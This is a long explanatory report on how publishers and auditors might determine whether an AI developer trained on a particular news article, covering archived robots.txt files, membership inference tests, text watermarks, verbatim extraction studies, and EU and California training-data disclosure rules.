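The Wayback Machine, like Common Crawl, keeps old robots.txt files. The GitHub user edsu (2023) compared its copies of The New York Times's file from August 17 and 18, 2023, to show roughly when the paper began to disallow OpenAI's GPTBot. For the ferry newspaper, a researcher could compare the last copy saved before the article was collected with the first one saved after. If both allow the crawler, it probably had permission at the time.

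*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who study training data. The group collected monthly Wayback Machine copies of robots.txt files and terms of service from 14,000 domains, covering January 2016 to April 2024. The domains had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora made from Common Crawl. Among the largest sources, sites that fully refused at least one of the crawlers studied accounted for 3% of the news text in 2023 and nearly 45% a year later.

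These figures measure how much of the text in C4 a developer could no longer collect if it obeyed the current rules. They don't measure how much was collected without permission, because Common Crawl collected the pages in April 2019 and a rule from 2024 doesn't show whether sites allowed its crawler then.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues extended the record for news sites with six sets of archived files. The share of reputable sites that refused at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. The share that refused Common Crawl's crawler was 33% in January 2024 and 41% in May 2024. A newspaper that published an article in March 2024 was therefore somewhat more likely to admit that crawler than to refuse it, but an auditor would need the newspaper's own file to know which it did.

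A robots.txt file can also make a site look more open than it was. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 486 reputable news sites that appeared to block two of Anthropic's crawler names at the server. About half had no robots.txt rule fully refusing either name. Terms of service may also forbid crawling that robots.txt allows. Longpre and colleagues estimated that terms restricting crawling covered 45% of the text in C4, and they declined to treat the absence of a rule as consent.

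Excluding a whole site from the Wayback Machine probably hides its old robots.txt files too. The file has an address on the site like any other page, and Graham wrote in 2017 that the archive's earlier exclusions had removed "the entire domain from view". No one appears to have published a direct test under the current system. Anyone could run one in a minute by entering the robots.txt address of an excluded newspaper, such as the Des Moines Register, and checking whether the exclusion notice appears. Excluding a single article should leave the file visible, while excluding certain years could hide the file for those years.

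Gaps in the Wayback Machine could bias research as well as individual audits. Longpre and colleagues left out domains that they couldn't retrieve from the archive. If publishers that exclude themselves from the archive are also more likely to refuse AI crawlers, which seems plausible, the study understated how many sites refused them.

Common Crawl keeps its own copies of robots.txt files, which researchers can use instead of the Wayback Machine's. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* used them to trace sites' rules back to January 2023.

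## Can tests on a model show that it was trained on a given page?

An editor who has recovered the ferry article's wording can use it to test a closed model. If the model reproduces several unusual paragraphs word for word, its training text almost certainly contained some copy of them. Most articles leave a much weaker trace. Statistical tests can sometimes detect that a developer used many of a newspaper's articles, but rarely that it used a particular one. Most of these tests also need information that developers of commercial models don't normally give outsiders.

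### What membership inference measures

Membership inference relies on a model predicting a text slightly better after training on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a test of programs that sort records into categories, and other researchers later adapted it to language models.

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. To test the ferry article, an auditor runs it through the model and notes the probability of each token that actually came next. The usual summary is the model's loss on the article:

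loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the loss would be 3.0. At 1 in 10 it would be 2.3, so a lower loss means better prediction.

The auditor turns the loss into a score, sets a threshold, and flags any article that scores beyond it as used in training. Some unused articles will also score beyond the threshold, perhaps because they consist of stock phrases that any model predicts well. The false positive rate is the share of unused articles that the test flags.

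Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much one article can change a model. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, each matched on source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. Then they repeated the last stage of base training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute, with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own run, which used the same training text without the insertions, shows how the model would otherwise have turned out.

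Among documents that appeared once, training lowered the loss by 0.022 on average compared with the unused partner, which means the model gave each token a probability about 2% higher. The inserted document improved more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real, but individual documents vary too much for the test to identify many of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified only 3.8% of the documents used.

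Suppose a newspaper group ran this test on 100,000 articles:

| Articles the developer used | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 200 | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

Even a 1% error rate produces about a thousand false accusations when the developer used few or none of the articles. The auditor doesn't know which row applies, because the test is meant to find out how many of the articles the developer used.

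These results are also better than an outsider could expect, because the test compared the model with a near-identical one trained without the inserted documents. Without that second model, the loss ranked a used document above an unused one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best score that needed only the model did so 57% of the time. None of these scores identified more than 1.6% of the used documents at a 1% false positive rate.

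When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. They didn't test news. Repetition made papers easier to detect. The test detected 14% of those that appeared twice in the training text, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, though the last figures are based on only about a hundred pairs each. An article that many sites had republished would therefore be easier to detect than one that stayed on the ferry newspaper's own site.

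Later training weakens the trace a document leaves in a model. Documents inserted near the start of the training stage tested kept at most 21% of their initial effect by its end. Turning the base model into a chatbot weakened the trace less, leaving 89% of the average effect. An ordinary web page probably enters training earlier, during a much longer stage that the experiment didn't repeat, so its trace might be even weaker.

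### Why the comparison texts matter so much

To set the threshold, the auditor needs articles that the developer didn't use for training but that otherwise resemble the ones under test. For a closed model, nobody outside the company knows for certain which articles were left out. The auditor can choose articles published after the model's training ended, but these also differ from older articles in other ways.

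WikiMIA, an early set of test questions for membership tests, compares Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023. The newer pages describe newer events, so a program can often separate the two groups by looking for recent names and dates. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs that did not use the model beat the published membership tests on several such collections. A good result on these collections may show only that a test can tell old text from new.

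Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried to remove these differences by matching texts that the developers of OLMo 2 had used with unused texts similar in vocabulary and, where they could, in date and quality. A simple program that counted words could no longer tell the two groups apart. They then ran 18 membership tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The best test ranked a used text above an unused one 68% of the time on average. One of the two best, which compares the loss with how far a standard compression program can shrink the text, was right only 59% of the time on text from the main training stage, which includes web pages. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then leveled off, so outsiders can't count on larger models being easier to test.

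When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the ranking scores changed by up to 42 percentage points. The choice of comparison texts can therefore affect the result more than the choice of test.

Differences in subject can be as misleading as differences in date. In the coin-flip experiment, training on some scientific papers also made it easier for the model to predict the papers that the researchers had left out. This indirect improvement (0.042) was larger than the improvement from including a paper (0.023). In more than 99.9% of trials, a test comparing 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers. A model could also predict the ferry article well because its developer had used other local newspapers' reports about ferries. Testing more articles from the same newspaper wouldn't correct this error, since they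 would all have the same advantage.

### The argument that these tests can't prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on Your Data, argue that no membership test on ordinary text can give convincing evidence about a commercial model, however good the test becomes. Their argument has four premises:

1. To convince a judge or another third party, the owner of a text must show that the test has a low false positive rate.
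2. For the ferry article, this rate is the chance that the test would flag it if the developer had trained the same model without it.
3. An outsider can't measure that chance, because the rest of the training text and the training method are secret, and training even one large model again would cost too much.
4. The substitutes that researchers have proposed measure something else.

If all four are true, the owner can't show that the test rarely gives false positives, and the developer can always say that this result is a false positive.

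Most of the disagreement is over the last premise. The most common substitute is to run the test on other articles that the model wasn't trained on and count how many it wrongly flags. But the error rate on those articles may differ from the error rate on the disputed one. Suppose the ferry article would have a low loss in half of all possible training runs that left it out, while every other unused article would always have a high loss. The auditor would see no errors on the other articles, even though the test had a 50% chance of wrongly flagging the ferry article.

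Choosing articles from just before and just after the end of training reduces the differences in date but limits the test to a few weeks of publication. A developer that gives April 2023 as its cutoff may have last collected pages from the newspaper in 2022, in which case the corpus contains no articles from March 2023. Developers also sometimes add newer text without changing the official cutoff, so the model may have been trained on some of the supposedly unused articles.

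A newspaper could instead compare how well the model predicts the published article and its unpublished drafts, which no crawler could have collected. But the model might predict the published version better because it is usually more polished. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained without any passage from her books would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and news stories mention Harry Potter.

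The argument is convincing for a single ordinary article and a closed model, but weaker when the developer has published its training text and method. Banaei and colleagues found that a second Allen Institute run, trained on the same text in a different order, was nearly as useful for comparison as the exact twin. An organization with enough money could produce such a run for an open model, though outsiders who can read the training text have little need for it.

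The conclusion is also about proof with a known error rate, which is a high standard. A test with well-chosen comparison articles can still provide evidence that a model was trained on a page, and may justify asking the developer for its records. But an auditor who reports "a 1% false positive rate" should add that the figure holds only if the comparison articles match as well as they appear to.

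### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence from many articles can add up. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs when they used their twin model as the comparison, and 87 when they used an earlier public version of the same model. Those numbers gave them an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents had been used, at a 5% false positive rate. A newspaper has thousands of articles, so it could supply enough for such a test, but finding an unused match for each one is difficult.

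*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) presents a method for answering separate questions about a document, a collection and particular documents within that collection.

One test divides a document into passages and computes several scores for each, including some based on the model's loss. It combines the scores with a formula fitted to documents already known to be in or out of the training data. It then compares each passage with passages from documents not used in training. This gives a p-value, roughly the share of those unused passages that score at least as high.

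Averaging the p-values directly could hide one revealing passage among many uninformative ones. Niu and colleagues therefore replace each p-value p with the cotangent of πp before averaging. A p-value of 0.5 becomes zero, while 0.001 becomes about 318. In a paper of eight passages, one passage at 0.001 and seven at 0.5 would give an average of about 40, while eight passages at 0.1 would give about 3.

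They then compare the document's result with the results for a separate set of unused documents:

p = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unused documents)

With 99 unused documents for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 100. A newspaper that wants stronger evidence about a single article needs more of these documents, however extreme that article's score is.

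To test the collection as a whole, the method compares all the document scores with all the scores from unused documents and tests whether the two groups differ by more than chance. To identify particular documents, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of choosing results from many tests, which here limits the average share of wrong identifications to 10%.

The researchers used four datasets. For books, they presumed that 105 titles from 2021 or earlier were in the training data and used 60 from 2023 as the unused texts, so the results may partly reflect the books' ages. For the other three datasets, they knew which texts the models had been trained on. They tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on scientific papers from its public training corpus and on papers that its developers had held out. For the last two datasets, they further trained existing models, on synthetic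 web-style articles in one case and medical questions and answers in the other.

| Test | Scientific papers | Synthetic articles | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used documents caught at a 1% false positive rate | 15.6% | 15.2% | 53.5% |
| Collections detected when half the documents were used | About 75% to 100% | 97% to 100% | 100% |
| Used documents correctly named in those collections | Under 10% | Under a third | About 75% |

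Of the three, the scientific papers are most like the ferry article, because they were part of a large general corpus. The model for the synthetic articles was trained on its 10,000 documents ten times, and the medical model was trained on its records twice. A developer that trained a small model mainly on one newspaper would be easier to catch than one that included the newspaper in a crawl of the whole web.

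For the scientific papers, the method detected nearly every collection of 100 in which half had been used in training, but it could identify fewer than one in ten of the individual papers used. Similarly, a newspaper might have good evidence that a developer had used its archive without knowing whether the ferry article was included.

All these error rates depend on the unused documents being a fair comparison. Niu and colleagues tested this with the medical records by choosing comparison records with more long answers. The method then identified more of the used records, but when only 10% of a collection had been used, the share of wrongly identified records exceeded the 10% limit. The two groups differed only in answer length and still came from the same medical website. The collection test also detects any difference between the groups, whatever its cause. If a newspaper compared its investigative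 reports with another paper's sports results, the test would probably find a difference even if the developer had used neither.

The November framework makes these conditions explicit and calculates how much a poor match can raise the error rate. But an outsider still has no sure way to check how good the match is, so the framework doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues.

### Planted strings and watermarks

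The comparison problem disappears if the publisher creates the possible texts itself and picks one at random to publish. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that adds a random nine-digit number to each article, with all billion possible numbers equally likely. A model that was not trained on the article has only a 1% chance of predicting the published number better than 99% of the alternatives. More generally, if the test requires the published string to rank among the top k of N possible strings, the false positive rate is at most k/N, whatever the model or its training text.

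A string added to a page to test whether a model was trained on it must be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to discuss it elsewhere, and the publisher must choose it at random. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) describes adding random characters to the ends of documents, perhaps hidden in the page's code, and measuring the model's loss on those characters alone.

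A planted string that appears only once is unlikely to be enough. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) notes that publishers must repeat such strings exactly across many documents, and that further training can weaken the trace. But some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, remove repeated passages, and software that extracts the article may also drop hidden text. The paper's own method plants invented facts in ordinary prose, which looks more like normal training text, but a newspaper could hardly do this on its news pages without misleading readers.

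*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark text with sequences of invisible characters inserted between the words. Each mark has two linked parts. The auditor later gives the model text containing one part and checks whether it produces the other. The publisher draws one mark at random from a set and keeps the rest for comparison, so the same k/N limit applies. In tests on two open models with 7 billion parameters, the method detected 96.7% of cases with no false positives. The marks also survived the software used to clean C4, Dolma and FineWeb.

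These tests covered fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small, selected set of documents. Marked documents made up 4% of the text in one successful case. A single newspaper's share of a web corpus is far smaller, so the detection rate for base training could be much lower. A developer that knew about the marks could also delete them by removing invisible characters.

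A watermark can also be part of the wording. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes that an author use a program to rephrase a text several times, each time with a different secret key that makes certain words slightly more likely. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a model consistently predicts the published versions better than the private ones across many documents, that suggests it trained on them. Few newspapers would want a program to reword every article, but the method might suit test questions or product descriptions.

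Planted marks are no help with an article that a crawler has already collected. The ferry newspaper could mark its future articles, but not the one it published in March 2024 and deleted in 2025. If an independent web archive captured a new article with the random string in the page's code, the capture would show that the newspaper had planted the string by that date and didn't pick a convenient one after seeing the model's results.

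### When a model reproduces the text

When a page has no planted marks, the most persuasive evidence that a model was trained on it is that the model can reproduce a long passage from it. If there were ten reasonable choices for each of the 50 words after the first paragraph of a news report, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible continuations. A model is very unlikely to produce the newspaper's exact version by luck, even in a million attempts.

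Reproducing a short passage is much less convincing evidence that a model was trained on it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the passages in its training text, but also for about 1.8% of similar passages that weren't in it. So prediction alone could explain about a quarter of the matches on the training passages.

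The auditor's question can also produce a false result, because any capable model can repeat a paragraph included in it. Cooper and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on comparable text that the model can't have trained on, and counting a passage as memorized only if its result exceeds the level found for that text. For the ferry article, the auditor could use local news published after the model's release. The comparison text must again be a good match, but a copied passage of several hundred words is much stronger evidence than a small difference in loss.

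Researchers have recovered very large amounts of some books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each one reproduced almost word for word:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
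| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by how much they had memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of another book still in copyright and of two older books in the public domain. Earlier work had recovered whole books from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Developers have since replaced all four commercial models, and the results don't show what current models would reproduce.

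Famous novels are the easiest texts to extract from a model, because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. Even so, when Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven copyrighted books, most attempts recovered 10% or less. A model is far less likely to reproduce, word for word, a local article about a ferry contract that was on one site for fifteen months.

A model's failure to reproduce an article doesn't show whether the developer used it, because developers can train models in ways that prevent copying. The developers of the open model Apertus planted passages from public-domain books in its training text and kept the model from learning certain tokens in sequence. *Apertus* (2025) reports that neither version of the model reproduced the passages, even those it had trained on 128 times.

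A model can also retain much more than it will ever write out. Cooper and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.1 70B and a set of books, a 50-token passage could count as memorized even if the model's chance of producing it was between 1 in 10²¹ and 1 in 10²⁷. A probability of about one in three for each token would put a passage in this range. An auditor could not find such a passage by prompting the model repeatedly, but could detect it immediately by reading the probabilities.

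### Using several archived versions of one article

Web archives can supply the text to test and a date by which it existed. The date matters for the comparison articles too, but an auditor shouldn't treat an archive's first capture of an article as its publication date. If the Wayback Machine first captured an article after the model's training ended, the developer may still have collected it months earlier.

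Archives may also hold several versions of the same article, which are much better matched than two different articles. Suppose the ferry newspaper changed "the council awarded the contract" to "the council provisionally awarded the contract" on March 10, 2024. An auditor could check which wording a model predicts better. That result alone would be weak evidence of which version the model was trained on, because one wording may be more natural English.

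The date of a crawl could help separate the two explanations. Of 200 articles that the newspaper edited after publication, Common Crawl might have captured 100 before the edit and 100 after it. A model that had trained on neither version should prefer the later wording about equally often in both groups, perhaps 60% of the time. If it preferred the later wording for 50% of the articles captured early and 70% of those captured late, chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 250 tries. Such a link between the model's preferences and the crawl dates would be hard to explain unless the developer had used that crawl or another collection from about the same time.

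This example is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have published such a test on archived news. The two groups might differ in other ways, because crawlers visit some kinds of article sooner than others. The edits would also have to be large enough to affect the loss, and 200 articles might be far too few.

In the closest published experiment, Banaei and colleagues inserted edited Wikipedia pages into a training run that already included the originals. Using the twin model for comparison, they ranked an inserted page above an edited page they had left out 95% of the time. This shows that a new version of a familiar text can leave a clear trace. But they compared edited versions of different pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a test can tell which version of the same page a model trained on.

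A test can also be weaker when the archived copy's text was extracted differently from the developer's. For 271 scientific papers, the same researchers inserted text extracted from one file format and tested the model on text extracted from another. The effect was about a third as large, though this estimate is rough.

### Whose copy did the developer use?

Even a perfect test would show only that the model had trained on the page's words, not where the developer got them. The source of a news agency story is especially hard to identify, because agencies send the same story to hundreds of newspapers.

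Deleting one copy of a text may make little difference to what a model can reproduce. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete exactly, removed them from its training text and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, because near-copies and shorter overlapping pieces remained in the training text and some passages were easy to predict. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. So a developer could truthfully say that it had removed a newspaper's pages while its model still reproduced the newspaper's articles from copies on other sites.

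Planted strings could help here if a publisher gave each recipient a different one. A news agency might put one string in the copy for its own site and a different one in the copy it sends to each newspaper. To test for proxy scraping, a publisher could put one hidden string in the page it sends to the Internet Archive's crawler and another in the page it sends to other visitors. If tests later indicated that a model had been trained on the archive's string, the developer probably obtained the text from the archive, directly or through someone else. No publisher seems to have reported trying this. The test would work only for new pages from publishers that still allow the archive's crawler.

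Rewriting weakens most of these tests. A developer may have another model paraphrase web pages before training, or may train on that model's answers instead of the pages. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical conversations and found that an existing membership test wrongly gave stronger signs of use for synthetic conversations than for the real ones, apparently because synthetic text is easier to predict. Paraphrasing the real conversations widened the gap.

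Huang and colleagues propose comparing the overall vocabulary and meaning of a model's answers with those of the suspected collection. In their medical and legal experiments, this worked even after paraphrasing. It could suit a specialized model trained on one company's records. A general chatbot draws on thousands of newspapers that use similar language, so a resemblance would be weak evidence about any one newspaper and no evidence about a single article. Text from one model can also influence another. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) traced sentences in some models' answers to the larger models that had supplied their training examples.

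### What commercial models let outsiders test

Most membership tests need the probability of every token in a text that the auditor supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model whose files are public. Ahmed and colleagues could not get them from the four commercial models, so they had to rely on the text of the answers. Probabilities for only the words a model generates wouldn't be enough, because it may never generate the ferry article.

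| Test | What the auditor needs from the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on one article | Probabilities for the supplied text | Matched unused articles |
| November 2026 framework | Probabilities for the supplied text | Unused documents and some known to have been used |
| Random string | Usually probabilities for the string | A string planted before collection |
| Invisible marks | Text answers | Marks planted before collection |
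| Reproduction of a passage | Text answers | The original wording and unused text for comparison |

The November framework requires the most from an outside auditor. The auditor needs some documents that the developer is known to have used. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might identify them, or that the auditor could use older Wikipedia pages and widely used public corpora. However, a formula fitted to Wikipedia may not work for local news. To test a fine-tuned model, the auditor also needs access to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

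For most commercial models, an editor whose withdrawn article contains no planted marks can only ask the model to reproduce it, with any web search turned off. Developers could give auditors the missing token probabilities under controlled conditions, but searching the training corpus would give a clearer answer.

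## What do disclosure rules and lawsuits reveal about training text?

Normally, only the developer can search a closed model's training corpus for the ferry article. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and US courts have let a few plaintiffs' lawyers search the data itself. The summaries are too general to show whether a developer used a particular article. Lawyers who search the data may find out, but they usually can't tell the public.

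### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, whether open or closed, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form companies must fill in. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 2, shows how a leading developer answered.

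| Subject | What the developer must give | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens, the top range |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links | Common Crawl, with no link or dates |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licenses, and for what type of content | "Other", a box that OpenAI added beside yes and no |
| Other private data | Names, if publicly known, or else a description | A general description |
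| Crawlers | Names, purposes and behavior | GPTBot, which OpenAI designed to respect robots.txt |
| Crawl period | First and last month | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Crawled sites | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content scraped | Types of site, but no domain names |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Text from other models | Names of the models, if they are on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialized models |

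Developers must publish the summary by the day of release for models released since August 2, 2025, and by August 2, 2027, for older models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can fill in the whole form without saying which Common Crawl crawls it used, which is what an auditor most needs to know. It has to name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type. The Commission gives snapshots of Common Crawl as an example of a public dataset. There are more than a hundred crawls, so if a developer drew on them evenly, each would be under 1% and none would have to be named separately. The Commission also forbids splitting a dataset to avoid reporting it, which suggests treating Common Crawl as a single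 dataset, as OpenAI did. But then the developer need only give its name and a link. An editor could find out whether the developer used the April 2024 crawl only if the developer had used only some of the crawls and explained how it chose them.

The form requires developers to disclose even less about licensed data, because the Commission assumes that rights holders know about the licenses they signed. That assumption is reasonable for a newspaper, but less so for a freelance reporter whose articles reached the developer through an aggregator.

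### The missing list of domains

The list of crawled domains could be the most useful part of the form. If a developer crawled 34.2 million domains, as many as in Common Crawl's latest release, its list of the top 10% would contain 3.4 million names. A local newspaper with thousands of articles would very likely be among them. Small and medium-sized companies only have to list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so few local newspapers would appear on their lists.

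Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers don't know whether to count the rule's 10% separately for text, images and video, or how to measure the size of a site's content. If a developer ranked all its sites together by file size, video sites could push newspapers down the list. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, had proposed a separate list for each type of content, with weights showing how much each domain contributed.

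Leading developers have left the list out. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assesses the summaries against the Commission's form. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on August 7, that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra summary four weeks later and described its main sources as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", government resources, document-sharing services and community sites. News sites aren't among the types it named, but that doesn't show that GPTBot skipped them.

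### What developers have published so far

For the first year, the leading companies mostly ignored the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) printed everything OpenAI, Google and Mistral had disclosed about their newest models' training data, and each description was a single paragraph. All three had signed a code of practice that commits them to publishing the summaries. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries to assess, according to Tech Policy Press.

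The prospect of fines seems to have helped get summaries published. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before enforcement began. By early December, AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, up from 39 in August. It also listed 46 models that AIAL thinks need a summary but don't have one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and several of Google's Gemini models.

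AIAL grades each summary separately for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The best grades went to smaller developers with open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, since AIAL can't check the answers against closed models' training data.

In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared eleven filings and found that the open developers generally relied on public datasets rather than running their own crawlers or buying licenses. Their summaries are therefore much more useful to an editor, who can download a named dataset and search it for the ferry article. Maynard also noted that nobody audits the answers and that the EU keeps no central register of summaries, so even finding them takes research.

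The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares companies' openness more broadly. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had made the criteria harder. They found companies especially secretive about training data. IBM scored 95 and was the only company to give outside parties such as auditors access to its training data. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index came out in December 2025, before most of the EU summaries, so some companies might score slightly better now.

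The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than thirty developers received them, and that one set of questions concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had published no summary. The AI Office doesn't seem to have fined anyone over a summary yet.

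### Checking a summary from outside

OpenAI names one crawler, GPTBot, and gives a crawl period that begins in March 2013. But GPTBot can't have collected anything in 2013, because OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and announced GPTBot in August 2023. In its California disclosure, OpenAI says instead that it began collecting data around 2018.

OpenAI may have obtained older pages from someone who had crawled them earlier, or it may have given the dates of the pages instead of the dates of collection. Developers are supposed to report public datasets in a different part of the form, so Common Crawl's older crawls shouldn't be the explanation. An auditor therefore can't assume that GPTBot collected everything from the stated period, or that a newspaper's rule for GPTBot applied to all of it.

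If OpenAI had listed the ferry newspaper's domain, an auditor could have checked the Wayback Machine's copies of the newspaper's robots.txt file. They might show that the file had disallowed GPTBot since August 2023. OpenAI would then have to explain whether it had collected the pages before that date, used another crawler or ignored the rule. If the file had allowed GPTBot, the listing would be plausible but still unconfirmed.

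If the Wayback Machine excluded the newspaper's whole site, the auditor could check the robots.txt files stored with Common Crawl's releases. If the newspaper had blocked both archives' crawlers at the server in 2025, both might lack its robots.txt rules for the last year of OpenAI's crawl period. The newspaper's server logs, if it kept them, could show when GPTBot visited.

Archives also help track changes to the summaries themselves. AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026) recorded that OpenAI had last updated its summary for that model on June 26. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is now dated July 29 but still labeled version 1. The Commission's form has a space for links to earlier versions, but AIAL found no such link in the June version. AIAL did save an archived copy of that version, and comparing it with the current one would show whether OpenAI changed the contents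 or only the date.

### Why a list of domains can't settle one article

From a complete domain list, the newspaper that published the ferry article could learn only that a developer had scraped a lot of its content and used at least some of it. The list ranks domains by how much the developer scraped, not how much its filters kept. If the developer scraped 10,000 of the newspaper's articles and kept 3,000, the ferry article would have a 30% chance of being among those kept, given no other information. The newspaper could have the same rank even if the filters had kept only one article.

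The crawl period doesn't help much either, because it covers the developer's entire crawl. A period of March 2013 to May 2026 includes the fifteen months when the ferry article was online, but the crawler may have visited the newspaper only in 2019. Even if it visited in March 2024, the list wouldn't show which version of the article it collected.

A domain's absence from the list is also weak evidence, since developers have to list only the sites they crawled themselves or had others crawl for them. The newspaper's domain wouldn't have to appear if the developer got the article from Common Crawl, or if a reader pasted it into ChatGPT and OpenAI later trained on the conversation. An article copied from an aggregator would count toward the aggregator's domain, and a small newspaper hosted on a blogging platform might appear only under the platform's name.

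The Commission knew that its form wouldn't answer questions about individual works. The law requires a summary, and the Commission decided that a list of every work would go beyond that. The AI Office may check that a developer filled in the form properly, but it won't check whether the developer used a specific article. For sites that aren't on the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a given domain. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention such a service. An answer about the domain would still leave the newspaper unsure about the article, although a developer able to search its records by domain could often search them by page address too.

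### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and does not exempt small companies, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Some security, aviation and defense systems are exempt.

Developers must publish on their websites a summary that covers twelve topics. They must identify the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and describe the kinds of data and the approximate number of data points. They must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed the data. The remaining topics are how they cleaned the data, when they collected it,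 when they first used it, and whether they used synthetic data.

Unlike the EU, California doesn't expressly ask for crawler names or a list of domains. Its requirement to give "sources or owners" could call for a lot of detail, depending on how courts interpret it. Legislators first considered requiring a description of each dataset, but changed this to a "high-level summary". Lawyers at the firm ECJ think a single summary of all the datasets is arguably contrary to the law's purpose, because readers couldn't tell which owner supplied which dataset.

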